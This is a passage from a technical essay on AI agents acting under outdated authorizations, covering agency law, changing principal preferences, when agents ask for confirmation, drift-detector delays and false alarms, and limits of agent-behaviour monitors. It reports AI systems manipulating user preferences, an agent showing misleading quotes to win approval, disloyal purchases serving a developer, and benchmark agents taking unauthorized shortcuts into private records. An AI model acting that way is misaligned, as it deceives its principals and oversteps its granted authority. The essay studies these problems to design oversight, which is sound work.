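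### Principals who want to bind themselves

A principal sometimes wants an earlier instruction to override their later wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Ordering the food would defeat the purpose of the first instruction, which was to protect her from such requests, but refusing would override an adult's decision about what to eat.

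The definition of a stale authorization does not resolve this. Alice might withdraw the instruction every evening and gladly give it again every morning, so it would be stale for a few hours a day. Firms can have the same problem, as when a board sets a spending cap in a calm month so that a worried manager cannot raise it during a shortage.

Appointing an agent is a weak way for a principal to bind her future self. Under section 3.10, she can revoke the agent's authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. Even if Alice promised the agent that she would never revoke its authority, her revocation would still end it. Section 8.09 also requires the agent to follow her lawful instructions, including the latest one.

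The main exception is a power given as security. Suppose a borrower gives a lender the power to sell some machinery if the loan goes unpaid. Because the power protects the lender, the borrower cannot withdraw it when payment is due. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it also survives the borrower's loss of capacity, and it can survive the borrower's death if the debt does. It ends when the borrower repays the loan, when using it becomes illegal or impossible, or when the lender gives it up. The American Law Institute distinguishes this power from an agent's ordinary authority because it serves the holder or a third party. Alice's instruction protects only Alice, so the exception does not cover her. A written instrument can also preserve an agent's authority after the principal loses mental capacity, but Alice still has capacity when she wants a hamburger.

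Software can offer something in between. Alice's assistant could wait 24 hours before accepting a change to the food rule, so that a settled change of mind would take effect but a craving would not. The board could let a manager lower the cap at once but require a second signature to raise it. These safeguards give more weight to lasting wishes without making the first decision permanent. They suit instructions that the principal meant as commitments, but for most authorizations, including the order for parts in case C, a delay would only prolong the waste.

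### Which wishes count when they change

People often change what they want because they learn something, such as that a supplier is under sanctions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses the proposal that an AI system should serve informed preferences, meaning what a person would want with more information or more thought, and treats it as a partial solution. The proposal works for cases A and B, and the definition of staleness uses the same idea, because it depends on what the principal would grant "knowing present conditions".

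Relying on a person's informed wishes does not settle what to do when those wishes change. Someone may take up a new way of life or come to value different things without having been mistaken before, in which case the later wishes are no better informed than the earlier ones. The assistant could follow the current wishes, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this risks shifting or manipulating them. It could also combine the wishes of the person's past, present and future selves, but then somebody has to decide how much weight to give each self.

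Carroll and colleagues formalise the problem by letting the principal's evaluation of the same event depend on a state of mind θ, which can change and which the AI can influence. If Rθ is the value that a person in state θ assigns to what happens at a given step, two of the possible objectives for the AI are:

initial wishes: add up Rθ₀ over all steps, where θ₀ is the state of mind at the start

present wishes: add up Rθₜ over all steps, where θₜ is the state of mind at step t

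In their example, an AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Once they have influenced him, he rates it at +100. Over ten steps, the present-wishes objective gives −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one. A system that maximises this total would therefore influence Bob in this way, although he did not want it beforehand.

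Sticking to Bob's initial wishes protects him only if he starts out disliking conspiracy content. If he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him that content, an effect Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They compare eight objectives and find that each one either can lead the system to influence people in undesirable ways or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal choice.

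This objection is weaker against an agent that only checks whether the principal still assents than against one that maximises the principal's future satisfaction. The first has no particular reason to change the principal's mind. But developers often train AI systems on people's approval, so the two can be hard to separate. A purchasing agent whose training rewarded approvals might learn to show the manager only the most expensive competing quotes, so that $12 looked reasonable and the manager sincerely approved it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard based only on expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

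One approach is to follow only legitimate changes in a principal's wishes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), for example, suggests that an AI should give more weight to judgements that people reach after considering all the information. This would exclude the manager's approval, because the agent chose the evidence, but it would not help with Alice, who may have thought carefully about her dinner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a general assistant with an ideal of good assistance, which society would have to work out. A good assistant would admit its uncertainty about what a person wants, respect values that may take priority over an immediate request, and let those values change without manipulating them. This advice is sensible, but the assistant would still have to decide whether Alice's health or her request comes first tonight.

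It is easier, at least formally, to decide whose wishes to follow when the principal is an organisation. Organisations hand authority from one person to the next, which has no equivalent between a single person's past and present selves. If a new director cancels a product that the old one loved, the new director has the right to do so, even if no better informed. The agent needs to know who currently speaks for the firm, but it doesn't have to compare the two directors' values itself.

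### Carrying agency law over to AI agents

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and then look for technical ways to meet them. They do not want courts to apply the law directly to software. Two parts of the law do not carry over. Software cannot consent to the relationship as a human agent does. A human agent who exceeds their authority may also have to pay for the loss, but the threat of a lawsuit does not deter a program.

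Kolt agrees that incentives work poorly on AI agents. Pay and penalties work on human agents because human agents have interests, and giving an AI agent a financial interest could create the conflict that agency law tries to prevent. AI agents also often fail from lack of competence, which a penalty would not fix. Supervision is difficult too, because an AI agent can act much faster than a person can check its work.

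Section 3.09 is also hard to apply because it depends on what the agent *should* conclude. Courts can ask what a reasonable person would have known, but Kolt notes that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent knows or should know. If news of the sanctions is in a database that the purchasing agent can search but has not searched, someone has to decide whether that counts as notice. A developer could list sources that the agent must check, but the rule would then become a condition check of the kind already described. Without such a list, the firm relies on the agent to detect relevant changes on its own, which agents did poorly in Santos-Grueiro's tests.

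Other parts of the law carry over better. Kolt describes authority as "a dynamic and iterative process of interpretation and interaction" and suggests training agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more often. The duty to pass on relevant facts may be even more useful. An agent that reports that the market price has fallen to $6 helps the firm correct the authorization, even if the agent doesn't draw the right conclusion itself.

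Desai and Riedl want developers to add loyalty and disclosure to the usual aims of making models helpful, honest and harmless. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350 for a model that another shop sells for $300, because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The agent followed its instructions but did not serve the user. An agent that decides for itself what its principal now wants has more room for this kind of disloyalty. It could present a choice that benefits its developer as a reading of the principal's latest wishes, and the principal would find this hard to disprove.

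### When to ask

Asking the principal avoids much of this guesswork, but it takes their time and delays the work. Kolt notes that too many requests for clarification undermine the point of delegating. People may also stop reading the requests carefully.

A simple calculation shows when a question is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the principal still wants the action. Suppose the action gains g if the principal wants it and loses L if not, and that asking costs c and produces a prompt, correct answer. The expected values are:

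- act without asking: pg − (1 − p)L
- do nothing: 0
- ask first: pg − c

Asking is better than acting when (1 − p)L > c, and better than doing nothing when pg > c. The agent should therefore ask when p is between c/g and 1 − c/L.

Suppose each wanted component is worth $5 more to the firm than it costs, each unwanted one wastes $10, and asking takes $50 of a manager's time. Let p be the probability that the firm wants the components. For an order of 1,000 units, the agent should ask if p is between 1 and 99.5 percent. For 20 units, the range shrinks to between 50 and 75 percent. For 10 units, asking is never worthwhile, and the agent should buy if p is above two-thirds.

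A costly delay can make it better to act without asking. If waiting for a reply costs d whenever the order turns out to be wanted, the agent should ask only when (1 − p)L is greater than c + pd. For the order of 1,000 units with p at 90 percent, the expected loss from acting without asking is $1,000. If the delay costs $500, asking costs $500 on average, so the agent should ask. If the delay costs $2,000, asking costs $1,850 on average, so the agent should place the order without asking.

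One question can also cover many orders. If the agent is 99.9 percent sure that the firm still wants the component, asking about a single order of 1,000 units is not worth $50. But ten such orders would waste $100,000 if the firm no longer wants the component. When all ten depend on the same answer, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.95 percent sure. This is essentially an argument for renewal, and it matters most in case C, where the agent sees no warning and would otherwise have no reason to ask.

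Desai and Riedl distinguish asking for clarification when the user gives the task from asking for confirmation just before acting. Confirmation is the useful one for stale authorizations, because clarification can resolve an ambiguity in the original grant but comes too early to reveal later changes. OpenAI designed its early Operator agent to ask before any significant or irreversible step. Such a rule depends on the agent's judgement of which steps are significant, and Desai and Riedl cite a 2025 newspaper report that Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 without consulting the user.

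They also recommend that the agent explain its plan before it does anything irreversible. In their example, somebody tells an assistant that a document urgently needs to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. An AI agent could say beforehand that it chose the expensive service because the user stressed urgency and set no price limit, and the user could then set one. The purchasing agent could write, "I am about to order 1,000 units because the production plan still includes this product." A manager who knew that the firm was leaving the product line would see the mistaken assumption, but might treat a request to approve $10,000 of parts as routine if it gave no reason.

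## Whether alarms come early enough and rarely enough

An agent that can question its principal still has to know when to ask, and a detector's alarm could prompt it. The alarm would have to come before the agent had done much damage, and false alarms would have to be rare enough that the principal kept reading alarms. Detection delay measures how late an alarm comes, and average run length (ARL) measures how rare false alarms are. Both are counted in observations, so a firm has to convert them into money, which is what it cares about.

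### A harm budget

Suppose a change makes each action cost the principal an extra ℓ dollars on average, and the principal can accept a total extra loss of B dollars before somebody steps in. On average, the alarm comes early enough if

ℓ × (detection delay + label lag) ≤ B

Label lag is the number of further actions the agent takes before anyone learns how a given action turned out. The lag is zero for a detector that reads market prices, because price quotes don't need to be labeled.

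Say a bad purchase costs the manufacturer $400, and the share of bad purchases rises from 2 to 12 percent. Each purchase then costs an extra $40 on average. If the firm can accept a loss of $4,000, it has 100 purchases in which to learn the outcomes and detect the change. With instant labels and an ARL of 10,000, the first-order delay formula gives

9.21 / KL ≤ 100, so KL ≥ 0.092

The rise from 2 to 12 percent has a KL divergence of 0.12, so a CUSUM designed to detect it passes, with an average delay of 77 purchases. A harm monitor that accepts up to 5 percent bad purchases does not pass. In the earlier betting example, it took about 244 actions to raise an alarm, and by then the firm would have lost nearly $10,000.

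The first-order formula overstates delays, as it did for prices. A finer calculation gives a CUSUM delay of a little under 50 purchases. For normally distributed data, the finer formula lowers the required KL from 0.092 to about 0.053, equivalent to a shift of 0.33 standard deviations instead of 0.43.

Meeting the condition keeps only the *average* loss within the budget. The delay varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of roughly half its mean. To stay within 100 purchases in 19 runs out of 20, the firm would need a KL of about 0.18 by the first-order formula, nearly twice what the condition requires.

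The agent's speed also matters, because the detector reads fewer price quotes before a faster agent uses up its budget of 100 purchases. At 20 purchases and one quote a day, the detector reads only five quotes, and the required KL rises to 1.84, a shift of almost two standard deviations. The price collapse in case A still easily exceeds that threshold. But an agent that makes 1,000 purchases a day would use up the budget in under two and a half hours, before the next daily quote arrived.

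Some actions must be caught before they happen even once. If the principal can tolerate a loss of at most $4,000 and a single payment to a sanctioned supplier brings a larger fine, a detector that learns from the outcome of that payment raises the alarm too late, however sensitive it is. Only a signal that comes before the payment helps, such as a match on the sanctions list.

Many agents take both reversible and irreversible actions. If one action in 500 would do irreversible harm after the change, and the alarm comes 100 actions after the change, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one harmful action happens before the alarm. If the figure is one in 50, the chance is 87 percent. The firm would gain more by making the agent ask before taking those actions than by tuning the detector. A cancellation period also helps. If the firm can cancel an order for three days, an alarm within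 those three days is early enough.

### Waiting to learn how actions turned out

Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* that detectors such as DDM, which monitor a system's error rate, assume labels are available immediately. But a bank learns of a loan default months after it made the loan, and a card company may not know that a payment was fraudulent until it has settled a dispute. Every action the agent takes while waiting for labels counts against the harm budget. The table shows how this delay affects the firm's 100 purchases, again with an ARL of 10,000 and the first-order formula.

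| Label lag, in purchases | Purchases left for detection | KL needed | Equivalent shift for normal data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0.092 | 0.43 standard deviations |
| 50 | 50 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.92 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 0 | none is enough | none is enough |

No threshold works in the last row, because the firm has spent its whole budget before the first outcome from after the change arrives. Lowering the threshold makes the detector react to weaker evidence, but any alarm before the budget runs out would still be a coincidence.

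Detecting the rise from 2 to 12 percent takes a little under 50 purchases, so the firm can tolerate a label lag of about 50 purchases. An agent that buys once a day takes seven weeks to make that many, which is probably long enough for the firm to receive a part and find out whether it was any good. An agent that buys 20 times a day takes two and a half days, and many parts would still be in transit.

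Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated this problem with a model that predicts whether technology workers will seek mental-health treatment. They ran 300 cases a day through the model while gradually weakening the link between one survey answer and the outcome. Their detector raised an alert whenever the model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell more than five percentage points below its starting value. With instant labels, the first alert came after about ten days, and with labels a week late, it came about a week later. With labels a month late, there was no alert in the 33-day simulation, although precision had fallen from 78 to 69 percent. The first alert was partly luck, because precision recovered for the next three readings before it dropped for good.

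Late labels can also describe conditions that no longer hold. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by how long the drift takes. At a ratio of 0.25, the conditions that produced a label still largely hold when it arrives, but at a ratio of 2, new conditions have completely replaced them. If the component's price falls over three months and the firm audits purchases six months later, the ratio is 2, and the audit describes purchases from a market that no longer exists. For a sudden change such as a sanctions order, any delay has this effect. Drift is also most likely to go unnoticed during the wait for labels, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

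If all labels are delayed equally, the error rate is accurate but out of date. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from the case where the outcome, or the system's own decision, affects which labels arrive. Suppose complaints about faulty parts reach the firm within a week, but nobody confirms that a part is good until a quarterly audit. Most labels for recent purchases will then be "bad", and a detector that compares them with last year's fully audited purchases will report a deterioration that hasn't happened. If the agent rejects a supplier, the firm never learns how that purchase would have turned out, so it can't tell from its data that the agent has become too cautious.

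### Ten detectors on sixteen datasets

The delay formulas assume a detector designed for the change that occurs, but many engineers use one from a software library with its default settings. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors with their default settings on 16 datasets, using nine configurations of a simple model whose errors the detectors monitored.

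An alarm counted as a true detection if it came within a fixed window after the drift began, and as false if it came outside any such window. Further alarms in the same window counted as repeats and cost nothing. The overall score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = share of drifts detected × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − average delay as a share of the window)

If a detector finds 80 percent of drifts, a quarter of its alarms are false, and its average delay is 30 percent of the window, its score is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.42.

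No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most drifts and was among the fastest, but it was among the more prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms but were slow. Gradual drift was generally the hardest to detect because performance never drops suddenly. This is a problem for authorizations, since prices and suppliers' habits often change gradually. Iovine and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably hurt some detectors' performance.

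They also ran three detectors on one artificial stream with gradual drift, varying the model whose errors the detectors monitored. The models were naive Bayes, a simple probability model; a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive; and an adaptive Hoeffding tree, which replaces branches that no longer predict well.

| Model monitored | Detector | Observations between false alarms | Average delay | Drifts missed |
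| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% |
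| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

With the same data and settings, DDM's false-alarm rate rises about 170-fold, from one in 238,456 observations to one in 1,408. The 238,456 figure may rest on very few alarms, since Iovine and colleagues note that the measure is undefined when there are fewer than two. Still, a firm shouldn't assume that a false-alarm rate it measured with one agent will hold for another, and it would have to measure the rate again if the agent's developer replaced the underlying model. A detector that monitors market prices doesn't have this problem, because the prices don't depend on which model the agent runs.

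The delays are also long compared with the harm budget. The shortest average in the table is 358 observations, more than three times the 100 purchases the budget allows, and the detector that achieved it missed 80 percent of the drifts. The comparison is slightly unfair to the detectors, because each action early in a gradual drift costs less than the full $40. But the averages exclude the drifts that a detector never found, which cost the most.

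DDM can also miss a change completely if the overall error rate stays the same. Wang and Abraham (2015), in *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data*, describe a model that inspects products. At first it catches 75 percent of the defective ones, and later only 25 percent. Over the same period it wrongly rejects fewer good products, so its overall error rate does not change. If missing a defective product costs the firm much more than rejecting a good one, the firm's losses grow while DDM raises no alarm.

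### Repeated tests that promise 5 percent

A monitor that repeats an ordinary 5 percent test on fresh data will almost certainly raise a false alarm before long, as with the 60 independent windows described earlier. Successive tests often share most of their data, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, simulated 100 observations whose average never changed. They tested for a change in the average after the 20th observation and after each later one, 81 tests in all. At the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm was about 23 percent. At the 0.5 percent level, it was 3.6 percent, still about seven times the rate set for a single test.

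They then monitored the confidence of a model that recognised handwritten digits, and later fed it a digit that was not in its training data. Two methods that repeated an ordinary test raised false alarms far more than 5 percent of the time. The change-point model with rising thresholds did better, though the version based on a t-test, which compares averages, still raised them about 10 percent of the time. Only a version that compares whole distributions came close to the intended 5 percent. A firm that wants a particular ARL should therefore run the detector on a long stretch of its own data from before any change and count the alarms.

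### How many alarms are real

The ARL does not give the chance that a particular alarm is real, which also depends on how often real changes happen. Suppose there is one real change per 50,000 observations, and the detector finds it. With an ARL of 10,000 there are about five false alarms over the same period, so only one alarm in six is real. If T is the average number of observations between real changes,

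share of alarms that are real ≈ 1 / (1 + T/ARL)

If the detector misses 40 percent of real changes, as DDM did with the Hoeffding tree, the share falls to about one in nine.

A longer ARL raises the share but also increases the delay. The table uses the rise in bad purchases from 2 to 12 percent and the finer delay calculation.

| ARL | Share of alarms that are real | Approximate delay, in purchases | Left for label lag out of 100 |
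| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 17% | 46 | 54 |
| 50,000 | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 450,000 | 90% | 78 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 84 | 16 |

The firm can meet its budget with alarms that are nearly always real if it learns the outcomes of purchases quickly. If it learns each outcome only 50 purchases later, it has to accept that most alarms will be false.

Five false alarms for every real one may be acceptable. If checking an alarm takes $50 of a manager's time, six alarms cost $300, and one of them stops a loss of at least $40 per purchase. But a manager who has found nothing wrong five times may not check the sixth alarm properly.

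Hospitals have long dealt with this problem. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the model's second version over 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 percent of the visits. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the flagged visits involved sepsis, depending on the health system.

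Out of 1,000 visits at the University of Michigan, about 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags 25 of those. It also flags 17 percent of the other 959, which is 163 visits. So only 25 of the 188 flagged visits, or 13 percent, are real cases. The model separates the two groups fairly well, but the share is low because visits without sepsis are more than 20 times as common as visits with it.

When the model caught a case, it typically flagged the patient two to ten hours before sepsis set in, so many of its alerts come early enough to be useful. Wong and colleagues still describe the alert burden as high and recommend suppressing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after each one. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using this version, so hospitals will adopt an alarm that is right one time in six, though adoption doesn't show whether staff read each alert carefully.

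### Two hundred agents at once

If the firm runs 200 agents, each with its own detector and an ARL of 10,000, together they produce a false alarm about every 50 steps. At 20 purchases per agent per day, that is one every two and a half days.

To return to one false alarm per 10,000 steps overall, the firm must set each detector's ARL to two million. This increases the first-order delay by about 58 percent, from ln(10,000)/KL to ln(2,000,000)/KL. By the finer formula, detecting a price shift of one standard deviation takes 26 quotes instead of 15. Detecting the rise in bad purchases takes about 90 purchases instead of just under 50, and the firm would have to learn the outcome of each purchase within ten more purchases.

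All this assumes the agents' data are independent. If all 200 buy in the same market, their detectors read the same prices and would raise false alarms together. The firm then needs only one price detector, with no correction. It makes sense to monitor shared conditions once and keep separate detectors for whatever differs between agents, such as their error rates.

A firm can have the same problem with a single agent if it monitors many things about that agent. In the mental-health simulation, Lafrance and colleagues also monitored the model's 22 inputs for changes in distribution, with an alert whenever the largest difference exceeded a fixed threshold. The simulated drift didn't change those distributions, but the monitor still raised an alert at 14 of 21 readings, because the largest of 22 random differences often exceeds the threshold.

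A firm with many agents may care more about the proportion of alarms that are false than about the number of false alarms. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) covers methods that limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. With these methods, strong evidence from several agents can lower the threshold for reporting a change in the others. This would help when one event, such as a new import duty, affects many agents but shows up clearly in only some of them. It would also suit a firm with a single reviewer, who wants most alarms to be real.

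The drawback of limiting the false discovery rate is that late changes are detected more slowly. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that such a limit is stricter than an ARL and that the threshold has to rise over time to maintain it. The threshold is therefore high by the time a late change occurs, and detection can take a long time. Authorizations tend to go stale late in their lives, so an ARL for each agent, adjusted for the number of agents, is probably the better choice for most firms.

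### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

In spring 2020, COVID-19 suddenly changed the conditions in which hospitals were using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, including at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning, in days after first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
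| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Between the first and sixth rows, the number of alerts per day rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. Nurses reported getting too many alerts, and the University of Michigan paused them three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's committee on clinical AI, which one of these researchers chaired, decided to turn the model off.

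A simple detector could probably have detected the change sooner. Over the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5 and 9.6 percent. In the week beginning on day 7, it was 10.6 percent, more than three standard deviations above its earlier average. A chart of that share, which needs no labels, would have raised an alarm by about day 14, one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. This estimate relies on hindsight and on pooled data from 24 hospitals, whereas Michigan would have had only its own, noisier figures.

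The choice of what to monitor would also have mattered. The number of alerts per day was still normal in the week beginning on day 7, because the hospitals were emptying, and first looked unusual a week later.

An early alarm would not have settled whether to turn the model off. Wong and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the alerts, and they point out that the share could have risen because hospitals cancelled routine surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average. Since a rise in alerts could mean either that the model was failing or that patients were sicker, somebody had to investigate. Michigan had a committee with the authority to act on the result.

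It also had nurses who noticed the problem because each unnecessary alert interrupted their work. Most stale authorizations are less conspicuous. An agent that pays $11 when the market price is $6 doesn't interrupt anybody, so a firm can't count on complaints to make up for a slow detector.

### How organisations monitor AI systems now

There is little official guidance on any of these choices. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers to study how organisations monitor deployed AI systems. They conclude that best practices and validated methods are still "nascent", and list performance baselines and alarm thresholds as a gap, and drift detection and missing labels as barriers. Their evidence dates from the first half of 2025, and commercial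 monitoring tools have been multiplying, so practice may have improved.

One workshop participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". A firm that has not decided who will review an alarm, and how fast, should add the expected response time to the detection delay when it works out its harm budget. If the agent makes 20 purchases a day and the reviewer takes two days to reply, waiting for the review uses up 40 of the 100 purchases. The firm can avoid this by having the alarm suspend the agent until somebody replies, but then every false alarm stops purchasing.

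Participants also asked how often to monitor. The harm budget gives at least a partial answer, because a firm that checks its data once every 50 purchases adds about 25 purchases to the average delay, and up to 50 in the worst case. Another participant warned that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, unless they are unhappy. A firm that relied on such surveys for labels would get few labels, mostly for bad outcomes.

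## Whether the monitored data show the drift that matters

Detection delays and false-alarm rates describe what happens when a change alters the data the detector reads. If the change doesn't alter those data, the detector will raise an alarm only by chance. Most monitors built for AI agents track the agent's own actions, such as which tools it calls and how often it hands work to other agents. Engineers usually log those actions anyway, and the logs can show drift in the agent's behaviour. The price fall in case A and the sanctions in case B happen outside the agent, so its logs may contain no trace of them.

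### Scores for what the agent does

Permission checks usually judge one action at a time, so they can miss a change in an agent's overall behavior. In a simulation in Fernandez (2026), *From Admission to Invariants*, safe reads and queries made up 72 percent of an agent's first 50 actions but only 26 percent of its last 50, when it mostly wrote data and sent messages. The agent had permission for all of these tools, so the check found no violations in either stretch and its output didn't show the change. Fernandez proves that this can happen with any enforcement rule that judges actions individually, and believes that every practical system works that way. This is true of most permission lists, but not of a cumulative limit such as the $120,000 purchasing budget, which depends on everything the agent has spent so far.

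Fernandez proposes saving a snapshot of the agent's behaviour from when the firm approved it, and scoring later behaviour against that snapshot:

score = 0.40 × change in tool mix + 0.35 × average tool risk + 0.25 × change in delegation depth

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The change in tool mix is measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no tool in common. The risk term uses ratings assigned to each tool in advance, such as 0.10 for a read. Delegation depth is the number of times agents have passed a task on. The risk term is odd in a measure of change because it does not refer to the snapshot. An agent whose approved work used tools with an average risk of 0.6 would score at least 0.21 without changing, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.20 used in most of the experiments.

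In an experiment with LangGraph, a framework for building agents, Fernandez ran 50 ordinary steps, then lowered the chance of picking a safe tool from 75 to 15 percent over the next 200 steps while the delegation depth rose from one to three. No enforcement rule triggered. In six runs, the score passed 0.20 an average of 126 steps after the shift began. By then, the chance of picking a safe tool had fallen to about 37 percent.

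The result shows that the arithmetic works, but it is little evidence about real agents. A simple program replaced the language model and picked tools with probabilities Fernandez had set. The induced drift used only permitted tools, so no rule could have triggered. The delay of 126 steps is hard to judge because the paper gives no false-alarm rate. The delay also depends on the speed of the drift. In a separate simulation, the score took 206 steps to pass the threshold when the tool mix shifted over 250 steps, and 744 when it shifted over 950.

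Fernandez also ran a detector that compared the agent with its own accumulating history. Its reading peaked at 0.39 and then fell to 0.27 while the drift continued, because the history came to include the new behaviour. A snapshot of the agent's behaviour from when the authorization was granted avoids this problem, and it suits authorizations better because the principal's approval was based on that behaviour.

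*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes RiskGate, a monitor that uses KL divergence directly. One channel compares the outcomes of the last 300 transactions with a reference distribution, and another does the same for the last 200 tool calls. For each channel, RiskGate simulates 5,000 windows from the reference and sets the threshold at the divergence that only 0.5 percent of them exceed. The chance of a false alarm from either channel is then at most about 1 percent per check. RiskGate checks repeatedly, so the chance over a month would be higher.

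Suppose half of the purchasing agent's calls request quotes and half place orders. By a rough calculation, the tool channel would raise an alarm when either kind exceeded about 60 percent of the last 200 calls. It would not respond to changes in how much the agent paid. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the channels cannot detect changes in amounts or recipients within one type of tool. They report no detection or false-alarm rates and leave empirical evaluation to later work, so it is not yet known how well RiskGate detects even the kinds of drift its channels do measure.

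Some monitors use even less information about the outside world. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that compares each user prompt with sentences about good working habits and past mistakes. Given one prompt that fits the good habits and one that suggests a lapse, it ranks them correctly 83 percent of the time, based on labels from a language model.

### Agents that leave valid limits

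Cao and colleagues built the Authorization Drift Benchmark to test whether agents respect a limit when breaking it would help with the task. It has 648 tasks in seven domains. Each task can be completed by a permitted route that takes effort, but also offers a tempting shortcut the agent isn't authorized to take. In one example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs, but it could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The replies from permitted tools contain details that make the shortcut look like a natural next step, but contain no instruction to take it. A program counts a run as drift if any tool call matches an entry on a prepared list of violations.

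The tests covered 13 models and 25,207 runs. The six models that completed at least 90 percent of their tasks broke a limit in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 3 percent, but it completed only 27 percent of its tasks. The tasks seldom forced a violation, since 86 percent of them had at least one run that succeeded within the limits.

These rates do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, and they kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. A human reviewer who audited 20 tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70 percent of them. The 13 models tested did not include the strongest now available.

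Li and colleagues describe "constraint drift", which can happen even if no single agent decides to overstep. They list five places where a rule can lose its force: memory, delegation, communication, record-keeping and optimisation for task success. For example, an agent summarising its instructions may turn "do not delete outside auth", where "auth" is a folder of code, into "clean up irrelevant files". They propose storing each rule as a signed record with a version number and an expiry date, and checking every critical action against the current records.

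Both problems concern limits that are still right, so solving them would not correct a stale authorization. As agents get better at obeying their limits, it matters more whether those limits still make sense. An agent with a perfect benchmark score would still treat $12 as an acceptable price in a $6 market, and a signed record would preserve the $12 cap through every handoff. Of the record's safeguards, only the expiry date would prompt anyone to reconsider the cap.

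### Which authorization an action belonged to

Even monitoring behaviour requires knowing which authorization each action came under, and ordinary logs often do not record it. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a principal to an agent. They prove that logs without a field for the delegation cannot show which delegation each action came under.

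| Event | Action | Trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A |
| 2 | Read messages in Slack | B |
| 3 | Read another file in Drive | A |
| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | B |
| 5 | Post a message in Slack | B |
| 6 | Write a file in Drive | A |

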